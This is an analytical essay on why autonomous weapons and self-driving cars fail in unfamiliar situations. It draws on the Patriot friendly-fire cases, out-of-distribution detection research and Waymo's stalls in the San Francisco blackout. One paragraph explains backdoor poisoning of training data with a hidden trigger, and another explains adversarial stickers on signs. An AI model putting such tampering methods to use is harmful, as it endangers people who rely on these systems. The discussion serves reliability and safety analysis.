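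Armies also get fewer chances to learn from mistakes. When a driverless taxi drives into a flood, the company can examine the vehicle and its recording, then issue a recall. A loitering munition destroys itself and its cameras, and the army that launched it may be unable to reach the site to find out what it hit. Without that information, the army can't fix the fault or count how often it occurs.

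### What an enemy does to an average

The failure formula depends on how often each kind of situation occurs. On a road, those frequencies change with the weather, the city and people's habits, while in war the enemy can change them on purpose.

Suppose a drone fails to recognise 1% of ordinary tanks and 90% of tanks under a certain type of netting. If only one tank in a hundred has the netting during tests, the drone misses about 1.9% of all tanks. The enemy then finds the weakness and puts that netting over half its tanks. The drone now misses 45.5% of them, even though its software hasn't changed.

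If an enemy could put an autonomous weapon in any situation it chose, the average failure rate from testing would not predict how often the weapon fails. The relevant figure would be the failure rate in the worst situation the enemy can create, which testers cannot measure if they have not thought of that situation. Real enemies are more limited, because they first have to discover the weakness, and defences such as netting cost money and take time to put up. The actual failure rate will lie somewhere between the tested average and the worst case, and it may rise during a war as the enemy learns.

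Small changes can mislead a machine. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes researchers who put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign to make the 3 look more like an 8, which led a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85 mph. In another experiment, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program classified it as an iPod. A misleading label might likewise cause a machine that clears explosives to miss a bomb.

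An enemy can also tamper with a weapon before it is used. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe backdoor attacks, in which someone adds doctored examples to the training data without changing their labels. The trained system behaves normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular marking on a vehicle. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the flaw because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

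When both sides use automated systems, neither can test how the two will interact. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, discusses a precedent from finance. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. The causes are disputed, but automated trading programs reacting to one another at least made the fall worse. Stock exchanges have since added automatic trading halts for when prices drop too quickly, but no outside authority can halt a battle in this way.

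### Failures that are certain but unspecified

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sets out four requirements for the data that an autonomous system collects in use: they must be complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data for which developers built and tested the system.

A weapon's data are incomplete if a wall hides the people behind its target. They can also be irrelevant to the decision, as when a heat sensor locates a person but cannot indicate whether he is surrendering. They are inaccurate if an enemy feeds a false position to the navigation system, or if dirt distorts an image. According to Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*, Holland Michel warned that in a certain light even a speck of dust on a sensor might cause an algorithm to classify a civilian object as military.

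Data can meet the first three requirements and still be out of alignment. Popular Science describes a hypothetical camera trained in the desert glare of an American missile range and then used on a foggy morning, when it might misinterpret the reflection of a headlight. Similarly, a weapon trained on Russian uniforms will be less reliable against soldiers in Chinese ones. The camera may deliver a perfect image in both cases, so checking the sensor would not reveal the problem.

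Holland Michel concludes that autonomous systems will inevitably have failures that nobody can anticipate, which he calls "known unknowns". Testers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how often new kinds of situation will turn up, even though they cannot say what those situations will be.

Whether a serious failure is inevitable depends on how often an army uses the weapon. If the chance of a serious failure is 1 in 10,000 per mission, the chance of at least one in *n* missions is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This chance is 0.1% after ten missions, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. A serious failure is close to certain for a large fleet in a long war, but unlikely for a weapon that an army uses a few times a year.

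Testers may be unable to anticipate every failure, but they can anticipate many. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company showed a video of software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The software marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets. Anyone who watched closely could have reported that fault before the software went into a weapon. Soldiers can look out for mistakes that testing has revealed, but they have no warning that an infrared sensor will register a cluster of hot radiators as a group of people if no test ever included one.

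In a UNIDIR press release (2021), Holland Michel goes further and calls autonomous systems unique in having failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". But nuclear power stations can also fail in unforeseen ways. At Three Mile Island in 1979, nobody had foreseen the combination of a leaking seal, a closed valve, a stuck valve and two unhelpful indicator lights. An autonomous weapon differs because it applies force in an environment that an enemy partly controls, often with nobody in a position to stop it.

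### The damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre accepts that complex systems will sometimes fail and asks how much harm follows. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it could do if it failed, before a human operator could correct it. This depends on how large its warhead is, how many shots it carries, how fast it attacks, how far it can travel and how long the operator takes to intervene.

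He illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical. All four could use the same sensor and software to recognise a radar, so the same error could affect any of them.

| Weapon | How it gets its target | Consequence if it mistakes a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person launches it at a known or likely radar | One wrong target, close to the intended one |
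| Harpy, a loitering munition | It searches a wide area by itself | One wrong target, anywhere in that area |
| Drone that asks permission | It searches, and a person approves each attack | One wrong target if the person approves it, then a chance to stop |
| Drone that attacks without permission | It searches and attacks by itself | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

As a rough example, suppose a drone carries eight missiles and a fault makes it fire one at a wrong target every ten minutes. If a supervisor notices and stops it after half an hour, it makes three wrong attacks. If there is no working link to the drone, it fires all eight missiles. Fifty drones with the same fault in the same conditions would make 150 wrong attacks with a working link and 400 without one.

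The argument holds even if autonomous weapons fail less often than other weapons, because a single failure can do much more damage. Scharre thinks armies should compare weapons on both the probability of failure and the damage it could do. He also doubts that armies can estimate the probability well. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

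A human operator can recognise a situation that nobody programmed the weapon to handle. During the 1999 Kosovo air campaign, an American crew was using a bomb's onboard camera to steer it towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. The weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field, and the crew's recording later showed the outline of a church and no identifiable radar. A bomb that flew to the same coordinates by itself would have hit the church.

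In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could reject the alarm without knowing its cause because he knew something about how nuclear wars would start that the system's model did not contain.

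In both stories people judged correctly, but a person can limit the damage only by noticing the error in time. The operators at Three Mile Island took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one. An autonomous weapon could use up its ammunition in less time. Scharre therefore thinks a supervisor who cannot understand or keep up with the machine offers very little protection.

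### One flaw in a hundred weapons

Scharre worries most that many copies of one weapon will fail together. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, each with a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If the failures are independent, the army should expect about one such attack. The chance of five or more is about 0.3%, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in 10 million.

Now suppose the 1% failure rate comes from a blind spot in software that all 100 drones share, and that they all meet the same conditions. There is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number of failures is still one, so a commander who knows only the average cannot tell the two cases apart.

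The spread of outcomes does differ. For *n* weapons that each fail with probability *p*, the variance in the number of failures is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *ρ* measures how closely the failures go together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if all the weapons fail or none does. The typical deviation from the average, which is the square root of the variance, is about 1 failure in the independent case and about 10 with the common blind spot. Even a weak link matters in a large fleet: with *ρ* at only 0.1, the typical deviation is already above 3.

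A shared flaw also weakens the evidence from testing. If every drone has a blind spot that appears only in the light conditions of one day in a hundred, an army that tests 300 drones on a single day has a 99% chance of missing it. After seeing no failures, the army might apply the rule of three and claim a failure rate of at most 1%, but it has run only one trial for this blind spot because all the drones flew in the same light. Testing a single drone on 300 different days would have about a 95% chance of revealing the flaw.

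An enemy who discovers the blind spot can create the bad conditions at will, so the 1% figure no longer applies. A shared flaw is therefore more dangerous in weapons than in a taxi fleet, where several cars may misread the same row of cones but nobody deliberately places cones to confuse them.

Scharre contrasts this with people, who he thinks differ too much for thousands of them to make the same mistake at once. The contrast is real, but he may overstate it, since soldiers learn from the same manuals. The best-documented failures of an automated weapon involved crews who had all learned to trust it.

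### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 22 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado descending towards the Ali Al Salem air base as an anti-radiation missile. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the software analysed features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent, and the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified. The aircraft's identification system should have answered the battery's radio query with a friendly signal, but it had failed, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British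 Parliament. The battery's crew had to approve the shot, and did. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures.

The British inquiry criticised the software's model of an anti-radiation missile. According to the inquiry's official summary, which a pilots' forum copied in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the criteria were based on the many types available worldwide and were therefore very broad. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Covering more kinds of missile had made the criteria more likely to match an aircraft. However, tighter criteria might have excluded a missile that nobody knew Iraq possessed.

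The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists the rules of engagement, crew training and the battery's "autonomous" operation as contributing factors. Here the word evidently means that the battery was working apart from the rest of the air defence network, since people were still approving its shots.

The second shootdown, of an American F/A-18 on 2 April, is harder to explain. According to Scharre, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference between radars. The operators brought the battery to "ready", unaware or forgetting that it was in an automatic mode and would fire at once. The missile it fired may then have locked on to the F/A-18 because the aircraft was nearby. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, states that the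 system misclassified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. The two accounts place the error in different parts of the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them (18%) shot down coalition aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one flight in 20,000. A rare mistake made up a large share of the engagements because there were only nine enemy missiles to engage, or one for every 4,500 or so friendly flights. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, they would have been about 0.2% of its engagements.

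The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for the war in which the army used them. In terms of the failure formula, the system met a very different mix of situations from the one its designers expected. The Board recommended more operator control, and safe corridors to keep returning friendly aircraft out of the situations that the software handled badly.

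These shootdowns support the premise that when a model has gaps, the right behaviour can differ from what the model recommends. They are much weaker evidence for failures that nobody can anticipate, because the army went to war with two weaknesses that earlier tests and exercises had already revealed. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the information never reached the crews' training. The Board found that the identification system's poor performance was already familiar from many exercises.

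Hawley traces the crews' behaviour to training that rewarded fast drills over judgement and to a culture of "trusting the system without question". A 2016 UNIDIR paper, as summarised in UNIDIR (2021), suggests that human-machine teams would not be enough by themselves to prevent unintended harm, and the Tornado case supports this. People did limit the damage, however. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the batteries on standby, which prevented a faulty classification from leading directly to another shot, though it didn't save the F/A-18. Scharre argues that a version of Patriot with no human control could have shot down far more friendly aircraft. This is plausible because batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, but nobody can know how many more would have been lost.

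Patriot provides the strongest evidence available on how an automated weapon fails in war, because official inquiries examined its failures. But that evidence covers only two shootdowns, both more than twenty years ago, and the full Defense Science Board report is secret.

### Newer evidence

The US Air Force's trial of an experimental target-recognition program is more relevant to modern machine learning. According to Defense One, Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021 that the program had been right perhaps 25% of the time, yet it had assigned its answers a confidence of 90%. Simpson blamed the wrong training data rather than the algorithm, in remarks quoted by Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021).

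The gap between confidence and accuracy matters more than the low accuracy. If a commander allows a weapon to attack whenever its software reports 90% confidence, he expects 10 wrong targets in 100. With the trial's figures, he would get 75. A confidence threshold protects against such errors only if the score falls when the data become unfamiliar, and in this trial it evidently did not fall enough. This supports the premise that nobody can rely on a system to detect when it is in conditions it can't handle.

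This is only one general's description of one experiment. He gave round figures, and "right 25% of the time" could mean that the program missed most targets, that it marked many harmless objects as targets, or both. Armies would also be unlikely to deploy a program that performed so badly in a trial. The result shows that such a failure can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often deployed weapons fail this way.

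Ukraine is the obvious source of combat evidence. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times all said that they leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. One of them, Aero Center, said it does this to protect civilians. These are manufacturers' statements of policy, and they don't measure how well the drones recognise targets. Claims that Russia's V2U selects its own targets come from the other side of the same war.

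An operator may choose a vehicle and leave onboard software to steer the drone for the last few hundred metres. The software then has to track one object for several seconds, but it does not have to decide whether the vehicle is military. Success at tracking is therefore little evidence that software can identify military vehicles, even though people may describe both tasks as AI targeting.

A different kind of error occurred in an American air campaign in which AI helped pick thousands of targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note identifying one target as a school, and American investigators considered their own forces likely responsible for the strike on it. The software was not an autonomous weapon, because it supported people who chose the targets. But the case shows that the model guiding an attack can lack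 a fact that is already on record.

The US Navy's accidents with drone boats in 2025 are weaker evidence of failures in modeling the environment. Sources attributed them to a combination of software failures and human error, but no breakdown of the causes has been published. A boat can collide because its software models other vessels poorly, because someone sends it the wrong command, or because two programs fail to exchange data.

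### Where automatic weapons work well

Patriot performed very well against the ballistic missiles it was designed to intercept. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The same software performed badly in some situations its designers had not planned for.

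Automatic defences succeed when their task needs only a simple model. The best-known example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships from missiles. C-RAM, an American system, defends bases on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A mortar round has no engine or pilot, so gravity and air resistance determine nearly all of its path. Software can therefore predict where it will land from a few radar readings, without information about who fired it or why.

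Friendly aircraft are the main complication, since C-RAM often protects air bases. The system automatically marks a no-fire sector around each aircraft, which it can track more precisely than a person could. An operator confirms every target before the gun fires and can react to situations the software was not built to handle.

At least 30 countries had similar defences in 2016 that could fire without waiting for approval, because a large salvo of missiles may arrive faster than people can respond. Scharre considers the risks of these systems manageable because they have the narrow tasks and targets that the ICRC described, they are connected to their crews by cable instead of radio, and the crews can physically switch them off.

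These conditions explain why the record of defensive systems does not show that a drone hunting vehicles near a village would be reliable. Such a drone has to distinguish between objects that look alike, and its operators cannot reach it if something goes wrong. The Tornado case also shows that a defensive weapon can lose its advantage when friendly aircraft fill the airspace it monitors for missiles.

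According to a 2015 paper in UNIDIR's list, experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first in the relatively "uncluttered" maritime environment. The open ocean has fewer civilians than a city, but communication is difficult under water, so a submarine drone may have to operate unsupervised for longer.

### When the radio link fails

An autonomous weapon that performs worse than a skilled pilot can still be more effective than a remotely piloted drone when the enemy jams the control link. Suppose a remotely piloted drone hits its target in 80% of flights where the link lasts, but under jamming the link lasts in only 30% of flights. The drone then hits its target in 24% of all flights. A drone with onboard guidance that hits its target in 50% of flights, jammed or not, is about twice as effective. Remote control would be better only if the link lasted in more than 62.5% of flights.

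The comparison should also include strikes on the wrong target. If the onboard software makes this error in 3% of flights, 100 flights bring 26 more hits on the intended targets and up to three strikes on something else. A commander might accept that error rate over an empty trench line, where the wrong target may be a burnt-out truck, but near a market it could mean dozens of deaths.

Designers also have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. Scharre describes three options. The drone can attack only targets a person has already approved, attack those targets and also use limited force to defend itself, or look for new targets of its own. Only the last requires software that can judge an unfamiliar scene without help, and Scharre finds the military value of that option the least clear.

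He also points out that jamming seldom blocks all communication. A person in a nearby vehicle may still be able to approve targets over a short-range link that resists jamming, since a single image needs little bandwidth. This is a good solution for an advanced air force, but it helps less with large numbers of cheap drones, because each would need suitable radio equipment and a person close enough to use it.

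### Machines and soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a call for a ban was premature. The argument for this view is that soldiers kill civilians and comrades by mistake, and some commit atrocities. A machine feels no fear or anger, and because it is expendable, it doesn't have to fire first at someone who may not be an enemy to survive.

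The war in Iraq provides an example of the human error that Arkin had in mind. Days after an automatic Patriot battery mistook the Tornado for a threat and shot it down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 in the same crowded environment. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it, destroying the radar but killing nobody.

Scharre accepts much of this. He expects that machines may do better than people under normal conditions but, in unexpected situations, make mistakes that people would not. Driverless cars show a similar pattern. It would be unreasonable to reject a weapon for making some mistakes if the soldiers it replaced would have killed more civilians.

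For driverless cars, though, the comparison rests on millions of recorded miles and police records of human crashes on the same streets. Nobody has equivalent figures for war. To get them, an army would have to count how often soldiers could have fired at the wrong person and how often they did, then do the same for a weapon in comparable conditions. Arkin's claim is therefore a reasonable prediction about what machines could achieve, but no measured rate supports it.

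Before a war, an army could partly compare soldiers with the weapon's software by showing both the same recorded scenes and counting their wrong decisions. This would show which does better on familiar scenes, but the recordings could not include tricks the enemy invents after seeing the weapon in action.

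## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and responding safely

People often notice when a situation is beyond their abilities. A driver who can't make out the road in fog, for example, slows down. The argument's third premise is that nobody can rely on an autonomous system to do the same. The Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program supports this premise, but one bad trial isn't enough to establish it, because engineers have built many detectors specifically to recognise unfamiliar situations.

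### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers use several overlapping terms for the unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data. An anomaly is any reading that departs from the usual pattern, including one from a broken sensor. For example, a cracked lens produces anomalous images of a familiar street. *NovPhy* (2023), using a definition from an American military research programme, describes a novelty as a situation that violates an assumption in the system's model of the world. A police officer waving cars through a red light is a novelty to a system that assumes drivers stop at red, even though the images may be ordinary.

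*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show that an input can be unfamiliar for different reasons. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training images may include too few examples. The software may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data. A monitor that only checks whether the car is in Europe would miss the last two problems.

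Detectors also have to distinguish uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. If a sign is blurred, the car can slow down and take another image, but more training on sharp images would not help much. A sharper image does not help if the software has never learned what the sign means.

### Distance from the training data

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it decides what the image shows. Developers can record where the features of the training images lie and then measure how far away a new image falls. Plain distance is misleading because some features vary much more than others, so a common method divides each difference by the usual spread of that feature. For features that vary independently, this gives the Mahalanobis distance *D*:

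*D*² = ((*x*₁ − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁)² + ((*x*₂ − *μ*₂)/*σ*₂)² + …

Here *x* is the new image's value for a feature, *μ* is the training average and *σ* is the standard deviation. Suppose one feature of pedestrian images has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. An image with values 10 and 70 is at distance 1, which is unremarkable. An image with values 15 and 50 is at distance 5, although its raw difference from the average is a quarter of the first image's. Developers then pick a threshold, for instance the distance that 95% of familiar images fall within, and the system raises an alarm for any image beyond it.

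This works best for things that look very different from the training data. A mannequin is shaped like a pedestrian, so their features may be similar. Unfamiliar things that resemble familiar ones are harder to detect, which Hodge and colleagues call an open challenge. They cite one encouraging result, in which Fort and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to detect such look-alikes with over 90% accuracy. However, the researchers had to give CLIP the names of the unfamiliar classes, so the method is a good way to lengthen a list of known objects but doesn't help with objects that nobody thought to name.

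### Disagreement among several models

Developers can also train several networks for the same task, each with a different random start or design. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs because the training data pushed them all towards the same answers. They may disagree on unfamiliar inputs, where nothing pushed them to agree.

Disagreement helps to tell missing knowledge from noise. Suppose four networks have to decide whether a shape is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If the image is blurred, all four may give each answer a 50% probability. If the object is unfamiliar, two may give "pedestrian" 100% and the other two "cyclist" 100%. The average is 50% in both cases, so a system that used only the average could not tell them apart. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, splits the total into two parts:

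uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement

The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. For the blurred image, each network's own uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement between the networks is 0. For the unfamiliar object, these values are reversed.

The method fails when the networks give the same wrong answer, which is likely if they learned from the same incomplete data. The three aircraft programs that misinterpreted the same input had the same weakness. Hodge and colleagues consider the usual versions of the method adequate for testing and for lower-risk systems, but not for most safety-critical systems while they are running.

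### Checking the operational design domain

A monitor can measure the conditions around the system instead of judging each image. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed one for a self-parking car. They started from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and traced it back to conditions that could cause it, such as fog or poor light. They then defined each condition numerically. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, and the thickest category of fog begins when visibility drops below 60 metres. As the car drives, a network of linked probabilities combines the current readings with evidence about the software and its training data. It estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is.

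Engineers can inspect such limits more easily than a threshold on hundreds of features, and they need to do so. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let an algorithm refine the limits from simulated drives, and one resulting rule covers driving faster than about 57 km/h in heavy rain. If its fog figure means metres of visibility, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the rule lets the car operate when visibility is at most 2,615 metres but not when it is better. That is backwards, probably because of which drives the simulator happened to produce.

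A monitor of this kind would miss a loose horse on a dry, sunny day, but a safety controller can sometimes protect against the horse without recognising it as unfamiliar. In a design by Musau and colleagues that the York review describes, software keeps calculating which positions and speeds the vehicle could reach in the next moments. If any of them is unsafe, a simpler controller takes over. The calculation depends on a model of how the vehicle moves, which is also incomplete. On unexpected ice, the calculation would be wrong about where the car can stop.

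### How well detectors perform

How well current detectors work depends on the data and the network, so no single score describes it. Hodge and colleagues report a comparison by Averly and Chao in which no detector did best across all datasets and networks. The best overall was one of the simplest, which checks how much probability the network gives to its top answer. A separate comparison of 20 methods found that detection became clearly worse when some training images had wrong labels, and that many methods could not tell a misclassified familiar object from an unfamiliar one.

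Results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose. A score of 95% means the detector caught 95% of the unfamiliar images in one collection, and testers cannot collect a representative sample of situations that nobody has anticipated. Hodge and colleagues add in their 2026 paper on edge cases that scores on fixed datasets hide local failures.

### When detection can be learned at all

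Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, asked whether any training method could guarantee good detection. The training data contain only familiar examples. Detection counts as learnable if some method produces detectors that satisfy

average error after *n* examples − error of the best available detector ≤ *ε*(*n*)

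where *ε*(*n*) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The same *ε*(*n*) has to work in every world under consideration, whatever unfamiliar things that world contains.

Researchers have proved that no training method can reliably find the best detector of unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone if the two kinds of input can overlap and no possible world is ruled out. For example, one imaginary city has no mannequins, while another has far more mannequins than people, and the mannequins look exactly like people. A developer who has only pictures of people gets the same training data in both cities, and therefore the same detector. But the best detector for the first city accepts human shapes as familiar, and the best one for the second flags them as unfamiliar. The developer's detector cannot do both, and more pictures of people would not help.

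Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, a detector is not always guaranteed to learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues showed that, for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so the guarantee may take effect only after an impossible amount of training.

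Detection is learnable under narrower conditions, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect a universal detector and need different methods for different settings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are less pessimistic. They note that detection works reasonably well in practice, and that several unlearnable cases become learnable under a weaker definition of learning, in which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. That weaker guarantee is less useful to a developer who doesn't know which case applies and so cannot tell when there are enough data.

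These theorems rule out a guarantee that a detector will catch every unfamiliar situation, which a developer would need to refute the third premise outright. They don't show that detectors fail on real roads.

### SAIL-ON's tests with deliberate surprises

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the SAIL-ON programme to build systems that act sensibly in situations their designers did not plan for. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), one group of teams created surprises and another built systems to detect, describe and adapt to them. The surprises covered eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Splitting the work made sense because developers who write their own surprises know what to look for.

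One of the test environments was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluator's results for one team's program. In each trial, the program played 100 games against three simple opponents. The evaluator introduced a change in one of the games and kept it for all the games that followed. The program detected between 32% and 90% of the changes, depending on their type and difficulty, and no rival did better in any category.

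Detecting changes more often did not mean the program coped with them better. It won 76% of games when nothing changed. In one category of change, it detected 32% of the changes and won 82% of games. In another, it detected 48%, twice the best rival's rate, but won 29% of games, barely above the 25% that each of four equally skilled players would win on average. The best rival won 43% in that category. Many changes evidently did not matter to the program's strategy, which fits the earlier objection that a model need only capture what affects the right action.

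These results come from one team in 2021, using a game with written rules and dozens of rounds in which to notice that something is wrong, whereas a car has only seconds. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) aims to bring the same tests closer to war by sorting military surprises into the programme's categories, but it describes planned experiments rather than results.

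### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar ones, and that 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A million scenes then include 100 unfamiliar ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises about 50,000 false alarms among the 999,900 familiar scenes, so about one alarm in 527 is real. If a car checks one scene a second, it gets a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

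A much larger share of the same detector's alarms are real where unfamiliar scenes are common. If they make up 1 scene in 100, as they might in the first days in a new city, about one alarm in six is real. The chance that an alarm is real therefore depends on the operational profile, as a failure rate does.

Developers can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar scenes. The table assumes that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for familiar and unfamiliar scenes, with the distance between them set to match the example.

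| False alarms per million scenes | Unfamiliar scenes caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 58 |
| 100 | 33 |
| 1 | 7 |

Combining several readings of the same scene works far better, provided the readings are independent. If the system responds only when at least four of five readings raise an alarm, it catches 98 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes and raises only about 30 false alarms per million. One published method combines measurements from successive stretches of sensor data using a formula by the statistician Ronald Fisher. For five independent readings, each unusual enough to occur by chance one time in ten, the formula gives a combined probability of about one in a hundred.

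Successive camera frames are not independent, though, because a reflection on wet tarmac that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably do so in the next. If all five looks always gave the same result, the four-out-of-five rule would remove none of the 50,000 false alarms. Waiting for the view to change makes the looks more independent, but five looks a second apart take four seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 80 metres. Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg only 5.6 seconds before it hit her.

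The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Easing off a car's accelerator slightly every 20 seconds would be annoying, but braking hard that often would be dangerous. Developers can therefore set a low threshold for slowing down or saving a recording, and a much higher one for an emergency stop. Hodge and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar situation need not be unsafe, so even a correct alarm may require no action.

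The third premise holds in a limited form. Detectors can reduce the risk from strange-looking objects and bad weather, so developers should include them. They are least reliable when an unfamiliar situation looks familiar, and in war an enemy will try to create such situations. A system must also respond safely to what it detects, which the Waymo taxi in San Antonio failed to do when it detected the floodwater and still drove into it.

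### Stopping as a fallback

A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer carry out its task as designed. For a car on a city street, stopping is often a good fallback because it removes most of the energy of a collision and gives remote staff time to look at the scene. But Koopman and Widen pointed out in 2024 that a car that stops to avoid a crash can block an ambulance. They also described mass strandings of robotaxis, including one attributed to a concert elsewhere that overloaded the mobile network. They asked what would happen if a disaster knocked out communications or traffic signals across a city.

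On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, or over 130,000 customers, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The traffic signals went dark, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too.

Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm its choice. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. During a larger power cut, so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed and cars waited at junctions for an answer. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals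 that day.

The most detailed account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with state regulators. It repeats Waymo's figures, which show that 829 of the company's cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these the car eventually drove on, so up to 64 ended with someone having to retrieve the car. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that emergency workers moved two more cars (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026), but the city's filing reports at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars.

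The first fire engine to reach the burning substation found a Waymo taxi in the way, and firefighters had to move it to let other units in. The city dispatched an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., but a disabled Waymo car blocked it, and it arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a unit on its way to a working fire near Grant Avenue, and the dispatcher who called Waymo at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline that afternoon and evening, totalling more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled taxi also delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

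Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. because the suspension didn't clear the cars already stuck in the street. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who help each car separately may then free one that another robotaxi still blocks. Waymo resumed service the next day.

According to the filing, the city could not fully separate delays caused by the cars from those caused by the power cut. Waymo argues that the stoppage count does not show how many cars needed help to proceed.

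### Requests that arrive together

During the power cut, Waymo's cars detected the dark traffic signals and had a suitable rule for them, so this was not really a failure to recognise an unfamiliar situation. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called it an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems.

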